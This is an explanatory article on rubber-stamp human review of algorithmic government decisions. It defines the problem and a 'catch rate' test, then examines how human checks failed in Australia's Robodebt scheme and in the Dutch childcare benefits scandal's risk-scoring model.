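# Rubber-stamp human review of algorithmic decisions in government

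## What rubber-stamp review means and how to recognise it

Governments use software to sort, score and decide people's cases, and they often ask an official to approve the result before it takes effect. Poland's public employment service worked this way from 2014 to 2019. An algorithm used data such as age, education and work history to place each job seeker in one of three categories, which determined how much support they could get. Job centre advisers had the authority to change the category. However, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU institutions' privacy watchdog), reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the result. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

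Rubber-stamp review is approval by an official who has the formal power to decide but whose review hardly ever affects the outcome. The official hardly ever overrides the system, which would mean replacing its output with a different decision. Engineers and lawyers speak of a "human in the loop" where a person must approve each output before it takes effect, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, points out that such a person can be in the loop without providing any oversight. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for a human who stamps the result. Rubber-stamping is older than automation, as AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on an Australian public law blog, observes. Software increases the scale of the problem, because one mistake in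 a program can produce a great many wrong decisions before anybody notices.

### Where the software comes in, and where the person sits

Software can select cases, score them, recommend an outcome or fix the outcome. Each leaves the official in a different place.

Some tools select the cases that officials review. Since 2019 the UK Home Office has used one to detect sham marriages, which sorts couples into green and red. According to Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), a red result can lead to interviews, house visits or a delay of up to seventy days. An official decides whether to investigate and what to conclude, but meets the couple only after the tool has marked them as suspect. Cases that a selection tool does not flag may get no human review, which would leave nobody to notice the ones it should have flagged.

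A risk score is a number or category that ranks people for attention or treatment, and the official sees it alongside the rest of the file. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers then chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. A score can influence a decision without recommending an outcome. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave those rated riskier more scrutiny. It said the tool was for allocating applications, not deciding them. Palmiotto notes that people of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer, though the gap in refusals does not show how much was due to the tool and how much to differences among the applications.

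A recommendation goes further by giving the official a finished answer to accept or replace. Nevada's employment department has planned to have generative AI draft rulings in contested cases for a referee to check. A referee who disagrees revises the draft, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could improve the system, but referees could also learn from it that agreeing with the draft causes less trouble.

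Review is a rubber stamp when software has fixed the result and an official still signs it. An automated decision may also involve no official at all. In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. Nobody pretended to review those cancellations, so they were automation rather than rubber-stamping.

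A single system can decide some cases itself and refer others to a person. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing. If they find a hit, it sends the application to a national office, where a person decides, so only approvals can be fully automatic.

The automated system under review need not use AI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers everything from programs that calculate a payment using a formula in legislation to machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. The "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, into which programmers wrote specialists' rules by hand, fall between the two. *What is ADM?*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information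 Commissioner's Office (ICO), also warns that automated decisions need not involve a complex algorithm.

How a reviewer can check a decision depends on the technology. A reviewer with the inputs can recalculate the result of a statutory formula and ask whether it was the right formula for the case. A learned model may have no steps to retrace, so the reviewer has to compare its answer with other evidence. An official with two minutes and no case file would struggle to check either.

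### Four conditions that look alike from outside

Complaints about rubber-stamping tend to run together four situations that have different causes and different cures.

Sometimes an official clicks or signs without considering the case, so no review takes place. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on private employers that use scoring tools in hiring, gives the example of a manager who reads the applications marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager's click looks the same for both groups. Similarly, an official who spot-checks one file in twenty has not reviewed the other nineteen.

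Sometimes the reviewer cannot change the result. A Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides could have studied a file carefully and it would have made no difference. A statute can also forbid changes, or the review screen can lack a field for a different answer.

A third kind of reviewer has the power but lacks the time or information to judge. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and argues that guards would have little more time to weigh an algorithm's warning. The figure describes border checks in general, so it is only suggestive. Reviewers with enough time may still lack information. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025), a resolution by the world's data protection authorities, holds that an overseer needs access to everything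 relevant to the decision. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes, describes a harder problem. An organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

Finally, the reviewer may be able to judge the output but defer to it anyway. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it against other evidence. Green (2022) distinguishes two forms of this bias in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. One of Green's examples is the Detroit police's arrest of a man based solely on a facial recognition match that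 was clearly incorrect.

Officials may also defer to a system to protect themselves. They may fear the consequences of overruling it if it later turns out to be right, and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, adds that people may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Training on the limits of software would do little to change this. Deference can also be sensible, if the system is more accurate than the reviewer. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, because reviewers would also often agree with a tool whose ratings were mostly sound. The EDPS relies on this evidence when it presents Durham's tool as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed it.

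These conditions occur together in real offices, as they did in the Polish job centres. Distinguishing them still matters when fixing a review process, because more time helps a hurried reviewer only if that reviewer is allowed to change the result.

### The counterfactual test

It is more useful to ask whether the outcome would change if the reviewer thought the system was wrong than whether a person was present. European regulators reason similarly. Several laws restrict solely automated decisions, which are those made with no meaningful human involvement. EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), count decisions as solely automated when a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result".

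Taken literally, the question tests only the reviewer's power. An official who never opens the file will never think the system wrong, however free he or she is to act on the thought. So it needs a companion: if the system were wrong, would the reviewer find out? Together the two give the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct:

$$\text{catch rate} = P(\text{reviewer notices the error} \mid \text{output wrong}) \times P(\text{outcome changes} \mid \text{reviewer notices the error})$$

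Skipped reviews, lack of time, missing information and automation bias reduce the share of errors that reviewers notice. Prohibitions on overriding the algorithm and fear of blame reduce the share of noticed errors that get corrected. Suppose reviewers in one office notice 60 of every 100 errors but get only 6 corrected, while reviewers in another notice 6 and correct them all. Both offices correct 6 errors in 100, but the first should look at its rules and managers, and the second at what its reviewers see and how much time they have.

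Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so investigators look for signs. Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Four are too little time, poor qualifications, weak support and missing information. The fifth is a process in which the person must adapt to the system rather than the reverse. The sixth is heavy personal liability, which suggests that the organisation wants somebody to blame. The seventh is whether the person has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so.

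A low override rate can be a misleading sign of rubber-stamping, because reviewers of a system that is rarely wrong will rarely disagree with it, even if they are ready to step in. Frequent overrides show that reviewers are not rubber-stamping, but they do not prove that review is doing good. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention rates. The word "meaningful" obscures this difference between influencing decisions and improving them. The EDPS reserves it for oversight that improves decisions, while the ICO asks whether a person has real influence over them. An official who overruled a good system at random would have plenty of influence but would make decisions worse.

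Review can also be real for some cases and a rubber stamp for others within the same process. In the ICO's hiring example, the green candidates get a real review and the red ones do not, so an average over all candidates would hide the lack of review for those with most to lose. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change. Having helped to design the system does not count as involvement.

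### Why governments want the software and the signature

Agencies use software partly because they have so many cases to process. By the end of March 2023, the UK had received more than 7.2 million applications to the scheme under which European residents could stay after Brexit, and it used automated tools to sort them and assign them to caseworkers. Agencies also hope software will make decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent, so that two people in the same position get the same answer whoever handles their file.

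Greater consistency leaves officials less discretion, which is their lawful freedom to choose among outcomes in an individual case. Statutes confer discretion with phrases such as "the Secretary may", or with tests such as whether somebody is a "fit and proper person". Legislators include it because rules written in advance do not fit everyone. Green describes human oversight as an attempt to combine uniformity from the algorithm with the official's judgement about the person. Green's survey found 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or recommend some version of this.

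The signature also has legal uses. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, explains that a system needs express statutory authority before it can make a decision under an Act. Drafters must also nominate someone who is ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the agency head, and the law then treats the system's decisions as that person's own. An agency head can therefore be answerable for thousands of decisions without having seen any of them. This gives the public someone to hold to account, but it is not a check on individual decisions and isn't presented as one.

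An organisation may also deliberately use a nominal reviewer to get around laws that restrict solely automated decisions, as both Wagner and Green warn. Drawing on work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that organisations put people into automated processes to correct errors, but also to justify decisions, carry responsibility or slow things down. A signature can serve some of those purposes with no review behind it. If the agency then tells the public that the signature is a safeguard, it is promising a check that did not take place. Even conscientious review has limits, and the Global Privacy Assembly does not regard oversight as an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

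The two aims also conflict. Careful review takes staff time, which the agency often bought the software to save. Managers therefore have a constant reason to keep reviews short, and review can become a rubber stamp without anyone intending it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method measures both halves of the catch rate in a working government office. Official inquiries give the closest view of how review works inside an office, because they can often obtain internal documents and question witnesses about who looked at what and on whose instructions. But they usually follow a scandal, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Testimony from reviewers can reveal haste, pressure and motive, but a handful of witnesses is too few to establish a rate. Administrative records show how often officials override the algorithm across a whole caseload, but not whether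 the officials who agreed with it were right to.

In an experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they know exactly how many the participants missed, but the setting is artificial and no claimant loses a benefit. In field studies, researchers watch real officials handle real cases, where the correct answer is often unknown. A court ruling establishes what the law accepts as a person's decision on one set of facts. Theory can explain why sensible people responding to ordinary incentives might sign whatever the system produces, but only the other methods can show how often they do.

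## Robodebt: what the Royal Commission found about the missing human check

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink welfare service, designed and operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In 2022 a new government appointed Catherine Holmes to lead a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Holmes heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Commission's overview of the scheme.

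Human Services took officials out of the process and later put some back, but kept using the same faulty calculation. The case therefore offers evidence about both removing and restoring human review.

### How a tax record became a debt

The scheme used software to compare two records of the same person's income. Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office what they paid each worker over a financial year. People on income support told Human Services what they earned each fortnight, because the Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13.

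Where the records disagreed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the tax figure, the system used income averaging, which divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average for a fortnight was more than a person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated part of that fortnight's benefit as an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, and it recovered the money from current benefits, from tax refunds or through debt collectors.

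Take a person who earned A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, then lost the job and correctly declared no income during 13 fortnights on benefit.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. An income of A$500 would reduce it by A$200. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and raise a debt of A$2,600. With the penalty, the person would owe A$2,860, even though they had followed the rules.

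Both original records are correct in this example. An official who checked the debt by confirming the annual total with the Taxation Office would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was about when the money arrived. Payslips or the employer could have shown that. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging over those dates would have produced no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

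The department left recipients to find this evidence. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. People who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would average it and raise a debt against them.

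### What officials did in each version

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the records was only a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle it, they required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. They seldom used averaging. When they did, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

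The department knew that debts calculated without that evidence could be inaccurate. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent of the averaged figures differed. That percentage does not separate trivial differences from large ones, but it was a strong warning against relying on averages alone.

Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four versions of the scheme. Officers ran the first manually from July 2015 while programmers built the online system. A pilot that year covered 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600, and about 60 per cent never responded. Holmes called the result alarming (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). At that rate, 60 per cent of cases in the full scheme could end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell,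 the department's secretary and most senior official, but a manager stopped it from reaching her.

Officers in the manual version could use payslips if a recipient sent them. Departmental officials described averaging as a "last resort", and Campbell repeated the phrase at the Commission's hearings. InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats not troubled by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022) reports Holmes's objection that the department could have contacted employers first. The law still allowed a proper check, but the procedure went straight to averaging when a recipient did not reply. With 60 per cent of people not replying, averaging would be the usual outcome. Of the four versions, this one came closest to rubber-stamp review, because an officer handled the case but the rule determined the debt.

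The second version, the Online Compliance Intervention, removed the officer. It began with a limited release in July 2016, and by September the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. Its planners expected most cases to be handled entirely online, and the savings depended on this. They deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct callers to the website. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online process.

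The Commission's main finding about this version was that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (p. 477, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The department therefore issued debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data without any review. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, Holmes also called the system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in force until somebody changed them.

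No official approved the debts in the online phase. Human review had been removed, not reduced to a rubber stamp, so this phase cannot show whether an official at the end of the process would have caught the errors.

The department also lacked a good way to learn about its mistakes. It reported that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. But that 20 per cent excluded everyone who had received a false debt. Someone who never saw the letter, and whose debt the system then calculated by averaging their income, would count among the 80 per cent.

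Officers still dealt with some online cases, but in January 2017 an anonymous Centrelink employee said that managers did not allow them to check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied. If so, officers could not have used proof of an error even when it was on file. The department dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect, but soon afterwards it introduced a manual check. Holmes treated this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

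That check came with the third version, Employment Income Confirmation, in February 2017. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The department also suspended averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review. The New Daily (2024) reported that the Public Service Commissioner later found that Campbell had caused averaging to resume. The online system had worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries. A fourth version, Check and Update Past Income, followed in October 2018.

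About four fifths of the scheme's reviews took place in its third and fourth versions, after the department had put staff back into the process. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the online phase, 681,292 in the third version and 247,459 in the fourth. These figures cover reviews rather than debts, and they do not measure how often an officer at the manual step stopped a debt.

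The step still might not have caught the main error. An officer might have noticed that the system had counted one employer twice, a known fault. But averaging remained the approved method when a recipient supplied nothing, and Holmes found that Tudge was not open to any significant change in the scheme's underlying processes. An officer who followed the rules carefully would still have charged the person in the example above.

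People who disputed a debt could reach another official, an authorised review officer. Luke Baker, who held that job from 2014 to 2017, told the Commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports his evidence that the debt team used to supply something to explain each debt but no longer did. Without that explanation, review officers would have found it hard to correct a wrong calculation.

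### Who noticed, and why the scheme continued

Many people noticed the error in Robodebt years before the scheme ended. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about the lack of testing as early as 2014. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and a help desk. She then went to more senior managers, and in January 2017 she emailed Campbell. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Riotact (2023) published accounts from other staff, who told the Commission that they had considered averaging illegal and unfair from the first day.

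In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging and stated that there would be no change to how officials assessed income. The committee approved it on 25 March.

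The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the submission. It concluded that Withnell knew and intended that automatic averaging would be central to the online system. Holmes had referred five other people to the anti-corruption commission. It found that one of them, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former social services minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

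Later legal advice had little more effect. An in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote in 2017 that the department could use averaging as a last resort, but cited no statute or case. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the practice was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge government decisions, gave the most direct rulings against averaging. Several of its members set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Human Services obeyed each ruling in the individual case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, though it should have considered doing so if it thought the members were wrong. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance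 of learning about them. The department could therefore limit the benefit of human review to the few people who reached it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies and could examine the whole scheme, opened an investigation in early 2017. Social Services first gave him only the new, favourable legal advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 document but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. The plan had included that opportunity from the start. The corruption finding against Wilson was for intentionally misleading this investigation.

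In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services staff had contributed to the report's text and recommendations, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). One of the officials, McNamara, told the Commission that this was quite normal and that the Ombudsman could reject their suggestions. That may be true of ordinary drafting comments, but an investigator cannot easily reject an account when the people supplying it have concealed the evidence against it. For the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, and it became one of the scheme's main defences.

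Litigation ended the practice in 2019, though not at the first attempt. After a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt. The department recalculated the debt at zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior counsel, who confirmed in September that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the income had been steady. The government then settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

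### What the scheme cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The second sum probably includes the first, since the government asserted debts of A$1.7 billion in total, against 453,000 people, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. Press reports valued the November 2020 class action settlement at A$1.8 billion, counting both repayments and compensation. These totals measure debts that the government could not support, and some people would have owed a smaller amount under a proper calculation.

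The welfare package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Holmes put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million. She also heard of several people who had died by suicide after Human Services raised debts against them. The department sometimes reviewed the individual case, but the deaths did not prompt it to examine the scheme as a whole.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

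The lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the key message of the Commission's report as "There should have been a human in the loop", in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Yet neither of the report's two recommendations on automation would require an official to approve each decision. In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It also said that people affected should have a clear route to a review, and that departments should explain on their websites in plain language that they use automation and how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider creating or expanding a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and bias.

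These measures fit the fault Holmes found. An outside expert who read the averaging rule could have seen that it would produce false income figures for anyone with irregular work. An officer who saw one file at a time and had to apply the rule was much less able to stop it.

Progress has been slow. The government accepted both recommendations in 2023, but a year later the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing". The government held a public consultation on the legal framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies.

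On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would implement both recommendations and also make human oversight mandatory, which they did not, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). It would cover unemployment payments and disability support, as well as aged care, where an algorithm now helps set people's funding. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The Attorney-General's spokesperson said only that consultations were continuing. More than three years after Holmes reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions in government.

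For now, agencies seek authority for one system at a time. Under guidance that the Office of Parliamentary Counsel updated in March 2026, an agency that needs legislation for an automated decision must consult the Attorney-General's Department before drafting starts. That could expose a legal problem like Robodebt's early, provided the agency discloses what its system will do. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the rulings against it, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the wider reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

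## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores and the officials who received them

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay all the support they had received. The affair came to public attention in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A self-learning model selected some of the applications that officials checked, and the officials could approve the applications it sent them. The case has become a standard example of the harm an algorithm can do, although the model did not reject claims itself.

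Four investigations cover different parts of the scandal. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, on how the benefits office had used nationality. That December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on what had happened to the parents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) drew on both to assess the model against human rights law. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), on why the scandal had been possible.

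### From application to risk score

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96 per cent for low earners. About 583,000 households receive it. The benefits office, a division of the tax administration, pays it in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess. Advance payment left the scheme open to abuse. The office was already focusing more on fraud when a criminal group registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, and that case increased its focus further.

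The office began using its risk classification model in 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a process with five steps:

1. The benefits system calculated an amount from the details the parent had entered and prepared a draft award.
2. The model compared the application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider.
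3. A scorecard gave points for each indicator, and the total produced a risk score between 0 and 1. Only an application that scored on several indicators could get a high total.
4. Once a month the system turned most drafts into formal decisions automatically, but held back those with the highest scores.
5. An official reviewed each of these by hand.

Accounts of the cut-off differ. According to staff, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. The office said that officials checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring of the rest.

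The model was self-learning in that staff regularly retrained it on new examples, after which some indicators disappeared and others were added. It could learn only from what the office itself counted as an incorrect application. If the examples came from earlier checks, the model could have learned to treat a form with a missing signature the same way as a fraudulent one.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax administration said it had used this since 2013, but nobody had documented the early training rounds, so the regulator could confirm it only from March 2016 to October 2018. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one alone. Citizenship could still decide a borderline case. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, a Dutch citizen's application that scored 0.78 would be paid automatically,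 while an otherwise identical one from a foreign applicant could score 0.81 and go to an official for checking.

Officials had a legitimate reason to consider nationality elsewhere in the process, because foreign applicants qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and gave applicants higher risk scores for not having Dutch nationality. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful, because a less intrusive method would have worked, and discriminatory, because it had no objective justification. Amnesty International went further and called it racial profiling. The government replied that asking about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, an argument Amnesty rejected.

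### What the official knew

The official who received a flagged application did not know why the model had selected it, as the tax administration confirmed to the regulator in writing. Officials could check the parent's details themselves, phone the parent, request documents by letter or invite the parent to the office. They could then approve the application in full or in part.

These reviewers could change the result, but they did not know why a score was high. An official who knew that a long distance to the nursery had raised the score could have asked about that and closed the file. Without a reason, the official had to look for any fault or ask the parent to prove the whole claim. Officials also could not tell from a high score whether the suspected problem was fraud, a typing error or an unusual but honest arrangement.

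The regulator and Amnesty describe the immediate effect of selection on families differently. According to the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, selection could delay payment of a new or changed amount, usually while the office waited for documents, and the office paid any arrears after approval. Amnesty, citing the same passage, writes that selection suspended benefits. The regulator's version is milder and closer to the tax administration's explanation, though for a family with a nursery bill due, a delay might have had the same effect as a suspension.

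Parents who asked which document was missing or which detail was wrong often got no answer. The model's secrecy does not account for this, because an official who could not explain a score could still have told a parent that a contract lacked a signature.

### How a small error became a large debt

The worst consequences came after the review. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely, the office could reclaim the entire benefit and stop future payments. Under this all-or-nothing reading of the law, the size of the debt depended on how much support the family had received, however small the error. Two families that each spent €12,000 on childcare and forgot one signature could owe different amounts if one had received more support than the other.

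| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cost covered | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | about €4,000 |
| Debt after the missing signature | €11,520 | about €4,000 |

The poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking for either. The parent then could not repay in instalments and had to repay the whole debt at once. Both families in the example would have exceeded the €3,000 limit. Amnesty, citing the 2020 parliamentary report, explains that the office used the limit to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

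This practice was closer to rubber-stamping than anything officials are known to have done with the risk scores. Without any machine learning, it used a sum of money to decide a question about a parent's state of mind, and no official considered the answer.

The office had a financial reason to be strict. It had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, using the money it recovered from suspected fraudsters, and it recovered nothing when an official accepted a parent's explanation.

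The courts offered little protection either. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. *Ongekend onrecht* concluded that the statute had not required such a harsh reading and that the administrative courts had helped to keep it in place. A parent could therefore appeal to a judge with full power to cancel the debt and still lose, because the judge applied the same rule as the office.

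### Investigations that began with people

The office also pursued families in groups. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team known as CAF to find people who organised fraud, concentrating on childcare agencies. Its investigations began with tips from the police, municipal health services or other tax departments. A tip might concern a childminder whose recorded hours were inconsistent, or several parents' accounts opened from one internet address. Staff then gathered data on all the parents connected to the case, including their nationalities.

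After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty also reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People made these selections using database queries and spreadsheets.

According to the tax news service Nextens, a daycare centre in Almere raised the alarm after half its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families in 2017 and called it disproportionately harsh. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised it to compensate parents in the Eindhoven case, but her superiors did not act on this.

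The tax administration told the regulator that it had not used the model to choose cases for CAF. It said staff had occasionally looked up the scores of parents already under investigation, to see whether many were high. This account deserves some caution. In July 2017 the administration had also told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete. Still, the known CAF cases started with tips about agencies or groups, which fits the administration's account.

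### Did officials rubber-stamp the model?

The risk scores arguably influenced the officials who received them. The model marked a family as suspect, the official could not question its reasons, and the family then had to prove its innocence. Amnesty argues that the model prevented accountability because its own users could not see how it worked. An official who assumed that a high score meant something was wrong would have had a strong incentive to keep looking until they found a problem.

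However, the model did not calculate a debt or recommend that the office reclaim one, so the official had no algorithmic decision to sign. Showing that officials deferred to the model would require knowing how few flagged applications they released unchanged. Even if they released few, they may have agreed with the model because it was often right, as may also have been the case with the Durham police tool.

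The number of applications sent to officials also limits how much of the scandal the model can explain. If officials received 100 a month, they would have received about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019, a fraction of the number of parents whom the state has since compensated. This estimate is rough, because the rule about scores above 0.8 did not cap the monthly number and one family could appear more than once. But the group investigations and the repayment rules affected many people without the use of a risk score.

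Without the model, the office would have chosen other applications to check, and a parent who had missed a signature would still have owed everything. A flagged parent might have faced a delay, some paperwork and a small correction if the all-or-nothing rule had not existed. This strongly supports the view that harsh policy caused most of the harm.

The model influenced which families lost their benefits, and careful review could not have corrected this. Suppose 10 in every 100 applicants have made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, whatever their nationality. If the office checks 40 of every 100 foreign applicants and 10 of every 100 Dutch ones, it will on average find four mistakes among the foreign applicants and one among the Dutch. Every finding is correct, yet foreign families lose their benefits four times as often. Reviewers can clear families that the model wrongly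 flagged, but they never see the unflagged Dutch families who made the same mistake.

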